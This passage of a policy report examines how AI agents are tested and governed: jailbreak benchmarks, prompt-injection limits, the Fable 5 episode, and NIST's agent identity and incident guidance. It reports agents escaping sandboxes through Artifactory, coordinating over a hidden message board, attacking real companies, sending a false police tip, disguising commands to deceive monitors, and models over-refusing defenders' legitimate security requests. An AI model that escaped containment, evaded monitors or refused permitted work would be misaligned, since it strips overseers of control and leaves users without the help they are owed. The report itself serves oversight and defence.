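The more strongly the runs were linked, the wider the interval for Mythos 5. If the links reduced the 43 runs to the equivalent of about 21 independent ones, the interval would widen to roughly 9 to 42 per cent. In the most extreme case, one agent started the misbehaviour, and the other eight would have behaved well if they had not found its messages. Without those eight, the record for Mythos 5 would be one in 35, the same as for GPT-5.6 Sol. This probably does not explain the whole difference between the two models, but the published counts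 are consistent with it.

The other five models did nothing out of bounds, but they had only 44 runs between them. If each had about nine, a model that goes out of bounds in as many as 30 per cent of runs could still have a clean record, so these results don't show that the five are safer than Mythos 5.

More runs would narrow these intervals, provided testers reset everything an agent could have changed, including its public accounts and posts. But even with more runs, a test with open internet access and no developers' filters would not measure the rate among ordinary customers.

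### No common way to test

Researchers have no agreed method for settling these choices. Even the names of attacks vary, and Iyer and colleagues found one well-known jailbreak method under 29 names in 376 papers. Studies of misbehaviour are even harder to combine because they measure it differently. METR reported cheating as a share of apparently successful runs, AISI counted every run with a prohibited action, and Li and colleagues had a panel of models decide whether an agent had broken a rule on purpose.

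Some benchmarks, including HarmBench, require everyone to use the same judge. This makes scores easier to compare, but that judge's errors affect everyone's scores. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, HarmBench's classifier missed 21 of the 48 successful attacks that the human reader found, many of them fake news or fake reviews. A fixed set of attacks also loses its value once developers have trained on it or attackers have found better ones.

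A sensible compromise would be for testers to run a fixed set of attacks to compare models, run fresh attacks with a stated budget of time and money to measure real resistance, and report the two results separately. They would also name the exact model version, the safeguards in place, the number of tries and the judge, as the three groups of critics recommend between them. Chouldechova and colleagues add that testers should measure the judge's error rate separately for each model, which few do now.

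Keeping detailed test records is not technically difficult, but they are hard to reconstruct afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues had to repeat experiments because the original records lacked the detail needed for reanalysis. If testers kept the outcome of every attempt, other researchers could recalculate the success rate for one try or a hundred, or apply a different judge to the same answers.

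## When a finding justifies a new requirement

Researchers have shown that attackers can hijack language models and that models can misbehave without any attacker. This does not settle what a government or standards body should require. Anyone who proposes a new requirement has to defend six claims:

1. The failure is real.
2. It will occur in ordinary use.
3. The harm is serious enough to matter.
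4. Existing rules do not already cover it.
5. The requirement would reduce it.
6. The benefit would exceed the cost.

A proposal can fail even when each of its six claims looks likely. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. Most of the studies described so far mainly address whether the failure is real.

### Limiting what an agent may do

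Nobody knows how to rule out prompt injection. One possible rule would therefore require organisations whose agents read text from outsiders to restrict each agent to the permissions its current task needs. Ordinary software outside the model would have to enforce these restrictions.

The failure is well established. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), attacks on four models' use of their permissions succeeded 90.55 per cent of the time on average when the agent chose each step as it went, and 79.05 per cent when it planned first. Adaptive attacks can still succeed even if models are improving. Known injections succeeded only 2.83 per cent of the time against GPT-5-mini with no added defences in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026), but Google DeepMind's adaptive attackers did much better against the newer Gemini 4 Argon.

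There is less evidence about ordinary use. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a large study of live systems by Khodayari and colleagues that found prompt injection to be prevalent. But a planted instruction does harm only if an agent obeys it, and there are few confirmed incidents. Still, an organisation cannot control who sends its agent hostile text, so it is reasonable to assume that someone will.

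David C suggests judging the possible harm by imagining that the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. The rule should therefore apply only to agents that could do serious damage, for instance by paying a false invoice.

"Least privilege" is an old principle, but organisations usually apply it to accounts, not tasks. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) point out in *AgentCap* that a hijacked agent need not break any access rule, because it uses permissions it already holds. A payroll manager may be entitled to read every salary record, but an assistant summarising that manager's mail needs none of them. Amending existing rules to limit permissions by task may be enough, without adding a new rule.

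There is good evidence that such limits work. AgentCap checks every command against a written policy before the command reaches a tool. If the command passes, AgentCap issues a signed token for that action. In the banking example, the token allows one call and expires after 30 seconds. AgentCap also tracks where important details came from, so it blocks a payment if the payee's name appears only in a stranger's document, but can allow it if the user named the same person.

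With AgentCap in place, no attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded across 949 tasks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent. Each test ran only once, with standard attacks. The policy is a bigger worry, because AgentCap will allow any harmful action that the policy allows. Policies are also easy to get wrong. The researchers' own checking tool found a mistake in their banking policy that made one permission impossible to obtain.

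The limits also make agents less useful. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a compromise in which one agent explores untrusted material and passes only short hints to a second agent, which can act. This kept much of the original agent's usefulness and greatly reduced successful attacks, though it offers no formal guarantee. Operators can adjust the balance between usefulness and security by changing how much the first agent may pass on.

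Suppose p is the yearly probability of a serious hijacking, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that risk the limits remove, and C is their yearly cost, including lost convenience. The limits are worthwhile if

p × r × L > C

If an attack has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, limits that remove 80 per cent of the risk are worth $40,000 a year. If the attacker could cause at most $1,000 of damage, the same limits are worth at most $40 a year.

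The same limits help when an agent misbehaves without an attacker. Sancho (2026), in *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, concludes from the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that organisations must control what a model can reach as well as what it knows. Software limits can have flaws too, as when OpenAI's agents escaped through Artifactory, but the case for this rule is strong wherever an agent can do something damaging or irreversible.

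### A pass mark on one jailbreak test

A much weaker proposal would let companies release a model only if it resisted at least 95 per cent of the attacks in one named jailbreak benchmark. People do use jailbreaks, and most developers test for them voluntarily, so there is a gap for a rule to fill. But the proposal falls short on harm, effectiveness and cost.

The benchmark score would not measure how much harm a forbidden answer could do, and someone who kept trying would probably still get one from a model that let through 5 per cent of attacks. Companies could also pass the benchmark by training their models on its attacks, or by making them refuse more requests, including legitimate ones.

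A rule requiring independent testers to try new attacks would catch models like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, against which unskilled attackers almost always succeeded, without telling developers in advance which attacks to train against. A crude minimum might also have kept that model out, so supporters could argue that it is better than none.

In June 2026 the US government did something similar in response to a single jailbreak. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon then showed officials a jailbreak that it said unlocked abilities that threatened national security, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

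Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that all eight other models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, also thought the prompts supported defensive work.

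Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. Officials may have had evidence they did not share, but on the public evidence the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged harmless programming requests more often.

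Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets someone do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. These criteria are much more informative about harm than a benchmark's success rate.

### Is safety a property of the model?

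A pass mark treats safety as something a developer can build into a model. *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2024 by Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects this idea. One example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a harmful page. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the model that writes it never sees the page. The model could avoid helping only by refusing to write ordinary emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

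Traditional safety engineers already think this way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that they assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas researchers who work on the most advanced models usually study them apart from any specific use.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which a model should always refuse to produce. They also think their argument is weaker for accidents, reward hacking and prompt injection. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements do not help anyone decide where a safeguard belongs.

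Later evidence supports this middle position by showing that both the model and the system around it affect behaviour. OpenAI's agents attacked infrastructure far less often when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, and the models that Li and colleagues tested broke rules at very different rates in the same simulated jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that open models added little risk in cybersecurity dates from 2024, before models could find and exploit software flaws better than most experts. It makes sense to hold developers responsible for training and testing their models, and the organisations that run agents responsible for permissions and monitoring.

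### Outdated standards and large firms

Some critics fear that standards will lock in immature practices. A committee can take years to revise a standard, while attackers change their methods within months. If a standard had required companies to block known injection phrases, they would now be paying for a defence that attackers can avoid by rewording their prompts.

This danger is greatest when a rule names a particular test or technique. A rule could instead state the required result, for example that a stranger's email must never be able to trigger a payment. Engineers could then adopt better methods as they appear, although assessors would find compliance harder to check. A fixed date for reviewing the rule would also help.

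Another objection is that standards favour large firms. A $200,000 assessment would take 10 per cent of a company's annual revenue if it earns $2 million, but 0.002 per cent if it earns $10 billion. Large companies can also spare staff to help write the rules. Anthropic has invited other developers to join its work on jailbreak severity, but the partners it names are among the world's largest technology companies.

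Regulators can reduce this problem by exempting some organisations. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defends rules that apply only to systems whose development exceeds a certain cost or amount of computing. It accepts that spending is a poor guide to danger, but considers it good enough for deciding who must register a system. Exemptions from permission limits should depend on what an agent can do rather than on spending, since a small firm's agent can also empty a bank account.

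### How much proof to demand

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should both rest on scientific evidence and help to produce it. According to Beckwith (2025), in *Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy*, they want to avoid policy driven by hype or political convenience, and note that standards of credible evidence differ between areas of policy. In an earlier article, 17 of the 20 authors had called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

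Responding to that earlier article, Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that demanding too much of it before acting can make it harder to obtain. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and a disaster may have no precedent. They give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful missions were weak evidence of safety before it was destroyed on its tenth.

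They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's use of scientific doubt to delay regulation. They add that five of the earlier article's 17 authors had company ties that the article did not list. This is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it does not show that the article's argument is wrong.

Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from "process" rules, which govern how they go about it. A ban on some uses of a model is a substantive rule, while a duty to register it, assess its risks or report incidents is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence.

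Developers may object that this paperwork is a burden and will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to do much of it, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded lawmakers. They call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". This understates the risk, because independent assessments can be expensive and reports are useful only if someone competent reads them.

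How much proof to demand should depend on what a rule costs and what it could prevent. Let q be the probability that a risk is real, B the harm a rule would prevent if it is, and C the rule's cost. The rule is worthwhile if q × B > C, or

q > C / B

If a reporting rule costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of harm, a 5 per cent chance that the risk is real is enough. A ban that costs $60 million and would prevent $100 million of harm needs a 60 per cent chance. Nobody can estimate these figures precisely for a new kind of risk, but the comparison shows why it makes little sense to hold all rules to the same evidence threshold.

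Bommasani and colleagues agree with Casper and colleagues that disagreement among experts should prompt policymakers to seek evidence faster. They differ mainly over how much to require of companies before anyone has demonstrated a risk. The events of 2026 support Casper and colleagues on this point. In June, there was no public evidence that AI agents would break into outside companies during tests, but a Claude model had already done so in April, and OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May.

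### Safeguards that hinder defenders

A safeguard that prevents one security problem can cause another. After the July attack, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. This meant giving a model real attack commands. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they blocked the requests. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

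Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. Analysing the log took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in it never left the company's systems. A defender without the hardware or skill to run such a model would have been worse off.

Fable had returned to service with its stricter filter about two weeks earlier. Nobody has shown that this filter caused the refusals, and Anthropic had deliberately made Fable's safeguards broad from the start. But the timing shows why regulators should consider the harm from extra refusals before they press a developer to block another technique.

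Hugging Face's experience was not unusual. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from students defending live computer systems in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused, or answered vaguely or evasively, 12.2 per cent of the time. The rate was 34.3 per cent for requests to analyse malware and 43.8 per cent for requests to make systems harder to attack.

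Models refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6 per cent of the others. When the team removed these statements from the requests, the rate fell to 13.7 per cent, although the students who made them may also have been asking for riskier things. The models may have learned to refuse requests that claim permission because people use such claims in jailbreaks. Current models may behave differently, but WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* reports that attackers have begun to exploit this by putting text in malware that makes models refuse to analyse it.

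Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models. A better remedy is to verify users' identities outside the conversation. WWT describes programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI that relax refusals for approved defenders. Someone could steal an approved account, so providers still need to monitor its use. Defenders also need approval before an attack, because they cannot wait for it during one. Any rule that requires models to refuse attackers should also require tests of how often they refuse defenders.

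### Rules that discourage disclosure

Companies hold much of the evidence on which future rules will depend, and badly designed penalties give them reasons not to collect or share it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that opposing lawyers can use engineers' emails about possible dangers against them in court. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar problem with testing. If a developer discovers that criminals can misuse its model in a way the developer cannot prevent, it must either withhold the model or admit that it knew of the risk, so it may prefer not to find out.

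Suppose a company faces a $10 million penalty if it reports an incident. If it stays silent, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone else will discover the incident and the company will face a $30 million penalty instead. The expected cost of silence is $6 million, so reporting is more expensive. A regulator could reverse this by cutting the penalty for prompt reports below $6 million or raising the penalty for concealment above $50 million.

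Such incentives can also mislead lawmakers when they write later rules. If incidents doubled from 100 to 200 a year while the share that companies reported fell from half to a tenth, the official count would fall from 50 to 20. Lawmakers might conclude that the problem was shrinking and relax the rules. Anthropic searched its own transcripts and found break-ins that the victims had not noticed. If each discovery had brought an automatic fine, it would have had a strong financial reason not to look.

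The Fable episode may have a similar effect. Security experts told Axios that developers who fear punishment might remove abilities that defenders use. Anthropic responded more constructively by inviting researchers to submit jailbreaks. But a smaller company that lost its main product for nearly three weeks might have decided to publish less about its weaknesses.

Lighter penalties for companies that disclose flaws could let careless ones off too easily. Regulators can limit this by reducing fines only for companies that report promptly and completely, and by leaving victims free to claim compensation. Casper and colleagues would also require companies to keep records and would protect whistleblowers, which would make it riskier to hide a finding. But a company that must record its findings can still avoid tests that might produce bad news. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders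 to lead the testing. Outside testers have less to lose from finding a flaw, provided the developer cannot cut off their access when they do.

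## Technical standards and guidance revised after the findings

Standards bodies and security agencies had been writing guidance on attacks against AI systems for more than a year before agents began breaking into other companies' computers. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies added a separate document for agents that act without instruction. Private companies can choose whether to follow this guidance unless a contract or law makes it binding.

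### A vocabulary and a list of questions

Researchers lack the agreed names for attacks that anyone writing rules about them needs. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* sorts attacks by when they occur in a system's life and by the attacker's aims, access and knowledge, and describes known defences. Its final version is dated 24 March 2025, according to NIST's page of related publications, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025). The taxonomy contains no requirements for an organisation to comply with, but a security team could use it to check that its tests cover data poisoning as well as prompt injection.

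NIST turned to agents in January 2026, when its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* named three sources of risk. The first is hostile data, such as an injected instruction or a poisoned training document, and the second is a model with a deliberate backdoor. The third is that "the behavior of uncompromised models may nonetheless pose a threat", for instance when a model games the wording of its task. NIST was therefore treating misbehaviour as a security problem nine months before it published anything devoted to the subject.

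NIST limited its request for information to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, excluding ordinary chatbots and the use of agents for cyberattacks. It asked which safeguards work in the model, in the surrounding software and in human oversight, and whether operators can undo what an agent has done. It also asked how to manage an agent's dealings with people who are not using it. Critics later found the October document thin on this subject. The request created no duties, and comments closed on 9 March.

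In February CAISI, the NIST centre behind the request, also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security. The problem it addresses is partly commercial, because companies may avoid agents they cannot trust or connect to one another.

### An identity for each agent

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents, because agents often work under a shared login or a person's own. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper's premise is that an organisation should be able to identify each agent. Booth, Fisher and colleagues ask whether an agent should keep one identity or receive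 a new one for each task, and how organisations should issue and revoke its credentials.

Over the summer, OpenAI's test agents shared one set of login details for the package store Artifactory. Staff could not tell from the login record alone which of many thousands of agents had misused the login, and cancelling it would have cut off all of them. In an August blog post, NIST described many of the identity problems with agents as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades".

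The February paper drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out ten tenets with three co-authors. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises what an organisation would have to do to follow them:

- give every agent its own identity, which staff can trace to whoever launched it
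- keep its access minimal, temporary and easy to revoke
- bring in a person when the stakes rise
- decide what the agent may do separately from what the agent decides to try
- record its actions in a log that it cannot alter and that reveals tampering.

NIST justifies the tenets on the grounds that "guardrails alone are insufficient". An organisation needs several of them at once to stop a confused deputy attack, in which an outsider uses a trusted program's authority. In the earlier example, a stranger used an email to instruct an assistant to send out the salary folder. Under the tenets, an assistant asked to summarise the morning's mail would get its own credential, valid for a few minutes and only for reading the inbox. If it tried to open the salary folder, ordinary software would check the attempt against that credential and refuse. If the assistant had used the payroll manager's login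 instead, the software would have treated the attempt as the payroll manager's own and allowed it.

Temporary access also limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. If theft is equally likely at any moment in a credential's life, the thief has on average half of that life left, which is 45 days for a 90-day credential and five minutes for a ten-minute one.

NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten tenets. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide with working examples. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), still lists the project as soliciting comments. A company can use the tenets now to design an agent system, but an auditor could not yet test against them.

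### Adapting the control catalogue

Many organisations already select their security measures from NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53. Its controls cover software in general, so NIST is writing "overlays" to adapt them to AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that the writer of an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, a control might require an organisation to remove access that a user no longer needs, after a period that the organisation chooses. An overlay for agents could treat the agent as the user and require removal at the end of each task, so that an assessor could check for a specific setting.

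NIST has made slow progress on its control overlays for AI. In August 2025 it published a concept paper that proposed five overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. More than 14 months later, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists only that paper and an annotated outline of one overlay. The outline covers predictive AI, which organisations use for tasks such as screening job applicants, and NIST (2026) plans to include its content in two internal reports. The two agent overlays remain proposals. In October the agency renamed the project to comply with the executive order on "super intelligence".

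An organisation that runs agents must therefore decide for itself how the general catalogue applies to them. Two careful organisations could reach quite different answers, particularly for groups of agents, where the catalogue gives the least guidance. The proposed overlays concentrate on protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they suit prompt injection and data theft better than misbehaviour like that seen in the British government's tests, where an agent invented several people to put pressure on a software volunteer.

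### Europe, ISO and five governments

Europe has gone further towards requirements that an assessor can test. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published EN 304 223 as a baseline for the security of AI models and systems. It is based on a voluntary British code of practice, and its 13 principles cover everything from design to the disposal of old models and data. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and an organisation that claims to conform must meet every requirement that applies to it.

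Developers and operators are required to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risk of granting them. Operators are also required to log what the system and its users do, so that they can investigate incidents. The permissions requirement is weaker than the task-by-task limits that the identity tenets recommend. For example, an email assistant needs access to shared folders for some of its work, so a company could grant that access permanently and still conform. An attacker could then exploit the access through an injected instruction.

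ISO/IEC 27090 deals with security threats specific to AI systems. ISO put a full draft to national standards bodies in 2025. The document gives guidance on threats such as poisoning but sets no requirements, so an auditor could not certify an organisation against it.

On 30 April 2026, agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, for critical infrastructure and defence. Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, reports that the agencies list five kinds of risk, concerning privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. They advise organisations to introduce agents gradually and to reassess them as threats change. The advice is sensible but general, and it covers attacks and misbehaviour together, which the American agencies separated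 six months later.

### What counts as a control incident

NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* on 16 October 2026. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA particularly has in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards.

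A control incident requires "significant uninstructed actions" that breach the operator's limits, which can be "explicit or implicit". The false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police broke no written rule, but any reasonable operator would have assumed that it was not allowed. It is harder to settle whether the tip was "significant", because the agencies leave a severity scale to future work and ask each organisation to set its own criteria in the meantime. Two laboratories could therefore count the same event differently.

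It can also be unclear whether an action was "uninstructed". Claude Opus 4.7 was partly following instructions when it attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. But a footnote lists exploiting "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error" as a possible control incident, which fits the internet connection that Anthropic and its partner had left open by mistake. Claude also continued after identifying the target as real, which nobody had asked it to do.

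The definition is also hard to apply to groups of agents. The agent that posted "GO" during the Hugging Face attack was not the operator and had no obvious hostile purpose, so the action it prompted should count as uninstructed. Because the definition covers "one or more" agents, an investigator can also treat the whole group as the source. However, the agencies do not say whether a different organisation's misbehaving agent is an "adversarial source". If it is, following its message would not be a control incident.

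The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. An agent's failed attempt on 8 May to make Artifactory fetch files from the internet would probably qualify. Recording that attempt would have given OpenAI a warning more than two weeks before its agents got through.

### Before an agent runs

The ten practices cover the stages of an incident from preparation to public reporting. The first concerns technical controls. Operators should give agents only the access their tasks need, discard each computing environment after one use, and route any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. They should look especially hard for ways an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without supervision. They also need a way to stop agents quickly and a written policy, enforced by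 software, for responding to particular events.

In clause 1.8, NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Ordinary security planning assumes that an organisation's own software is not looking for weaknesses in its defences. A flaw that staff might once have scheduled for repair the following month becomes urgent if thousands of agents will be probing it the same day.

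Operators should test their controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them. They should use AI testers only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems, because a capable agent may be both the best at finding weaknesses in a sandbox and the most likely to use them to escape.

Under the second practice, which concerns staff, organisations should hold drills, score the severity of incidents, bring in outside auditors, and open a channel for outsiders to report an agent's behaviour. Senior leaders should approve a training run, test or release only if they are satisfied with the risk. According to the National Law Review, one assessment can cover several runs. This keeps the work manageable for a laboratory that launches tens of thousands of agents, but the assessment may miss a feature specific to one task, such as the task being impossible.

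Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders a team of agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing. Testing the whole team is important because one agent may have handed its work to another.

### Detecting and stopping an agent

Under the third practice, operators define what each agent may do, then monitor the model, the software around it, the computer and the network. They should place "canaries", decoys that no legitimate task would touch, such as a fake password in a forbidden folder. If an agent uses the password, operators know it has crossed a boundary.

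The fourth practice is to treat the monitoring tools as possible targets. Operators should keep agents away from monitoring processes and logs, attack their own monitors to find weaknesses, and assume that an agent's output may contain something meant to deceive the monitor. The summer's incidents justify this caution, since some agents disguised their commands and one tried prompt injection on other AI tools.

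Under the fifth practice, organisations should preserve model weights, test environments and logs, including the commands that safeguards rejected, as far as an investigation needs them. People should verify the main facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. METR's investigation at OpenAI would not have met the last condition, because it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. Using an outside model would remove this conflict of interest, but a developer would have to let a competitor's system read its confidential records.

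The sixth practice covers shutdown. Software should automatically stop the affected agents and pause similar ones, and staff should revoke any credentials the agents accessed and rebuild the environments. Operators also need a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. This rule is strict but sensible, because an agent could otherwise disable its monitor and keep running.

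Participants at NIST's workshop in May had already identified some of the same needs. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they thought isolating one computer might not contain an agent with access to many connected services, so responders might have to cut off its permissions instead. They also said that models can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce.

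### Restarting and reporting

The seventh and most demanding practice covers what an organisation should do before restarting agents. The organisation should rebuild from versions it has verified and repair or report the flaws the agents used. It should then confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. It should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did, and write down the risk that remains.

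Replaying recorded commands shows only whether the old escape route is closed. To learn what an agent would try next, testers have to run it again, probably many times, though the agencies do not specify how many. If an agent escapes in 5 per cent of runs, ten independent reruns will show no escape about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). Testers would need 59 independent runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one escape.

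Incidents during training need particular care, because penalising a model for misbehaviour can teach it to hide the misbehaviour. National Law Review describes the agencies' approach as "training-safe recovery", which means that a fix should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect. This is a good goal, but nobody knows a reliable way to achieve it, so an assessor would struggle to judge whether a developer had complied.

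The last three practices cover disclosure. Organisations should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target, and share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' security staff. They should meet their legal reporting duties and then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses. Where appropriate, they should inform the public as early as feasible.

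### Findings and clauses

Several clauses closely match what went wrong in 2026. The last column of the table below shows whether the agencies cite the finding as the reason for the clause.

| Finding | Clause | What operators should do | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in British and Anthropic tests had open internet access | 1.5 | Limit network access "via a strict allowlist where possible" | Correspondence only |
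| Testers had not told agents to leave real people alone | 1.3 | Give instructions that "clearly identify the task scope" and any restrictions | Correspondence only |
| OpenAI's agents turned a package store into a message board | 1.2 | Limit agents to "intended channels to prevent unauthorized coordination" | Correspondence only |
| OpenAI resumed tests after a partial fix, and agents escaped again within a day | Practice 7 | Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Correspondence only |

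Clauses 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 do not name any company or incident, and neither does the National Law Review's account of practice 7. The project also began before the public knew of the break-ins. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST presents the practices as progress on the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to include AI in incident-response doctrine. Raunak and Cihon quoted that instruction at the workshop on 14 May, two months before OpenAI's disclosure.

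The summer's events very probably still shaped the details. Clause 1.2 is unusual in a security document unless someone has seen agents organise themselves through an unintended channel. A consortium group on agent containment also commented on the text, and its members are likely to have followed the news. But this evidence is circumstantial, so a lawyer or regulator should not cite the clauses as the government's findings about OpenAI.

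An allowlist, which blocks every address except those the operator has approved, would have prevented most of the British and Anthropic cases. It would have helped much less at OpenAI, where agents escaped through Artifactory, a service they were allowed to use and that could reach the internet. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*, a commentary by a security researcher, describes seven similar cases in which coding agents escaped their sandboxes through trusted software outside the sandbox. Operators who follow clause 1.5 therefore need to examine what each approved service can do on an agent's behalf.

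Writing clearer instructions under clause 1.3 would take little effort, but many of OpenAI's agents understood the limits of their task and ignored them. Clause 1.2 also advises single-use environments, which look more promising because a message board lasts only as long as the computer that stores it. But agents need some shared services, and the agencies qualify this advice with "where possible". A laboratory could therefore follow the clause and still keep a single shared package store.

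Practice 7 might have made the largest difference at OpenAI, which resumed hacking tests two days after finding the Artifactory break-in. The practice would have required staff to explain how the agents had gained access and to test every layer of containment, not only the one that failed. This could have revealed the message board. These checks would also have taken longer than two days, which is presumably why organisations under pressure to release a model are tempted to skip them.

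### What the developers changed

OpenAI has made the changes most disruptive to its own work. According to SC Media's commentary, by 26 August the company had moved staff to security, safety and alignment work and delayed other research, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also told lawmakers that it was developing automated shutdown, which the sixth practice recommends. The training pause matters because OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to training, and better sandboxes would not have removed that cause.

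Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, when it disclosed that Claude had misused government websites. The suspension is stricter than clause 1.5, which allows access to approved addresses. It should prevent more false tips, but it makes tests less realistic. An agent that behaves well on a copy of a website may have recognised it as a copy, and Anthropic will learn less about how Claude treats real organisations. An allowlist of sites whose owners have agreed to take part would lose less information.

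The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faces the same choice between realistic tests and safe ones. Its staff responded to the July alert as quickly as the sixth practice would require, but the agents had already been active for three days. To follow the October practices, AISI would have to restrict network access, tell agents plainly to leave outsiders alone, and monitor specifically for agents that don't.

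The organisations set these rules themselves and can reverse them, and outsiders have little means of checking most of them. Even a voluntary standard would help, because auditors would have something definite to examine when a company publicly claims to follow it.

### Do the practices neglect the victims?

The critic in TechRadar objected both to the exclusion of injected actions and to the neglect of the organisations that agents break into.

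In a footnote, NIST, NSA and CISA cite the existing legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers anything that unlawfully endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. This answers much of the objection about injection, because under that definition the owner of a hijacked assistant already has incident-response guidance to follow. The agencies add that one event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. In July, the same actions were a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

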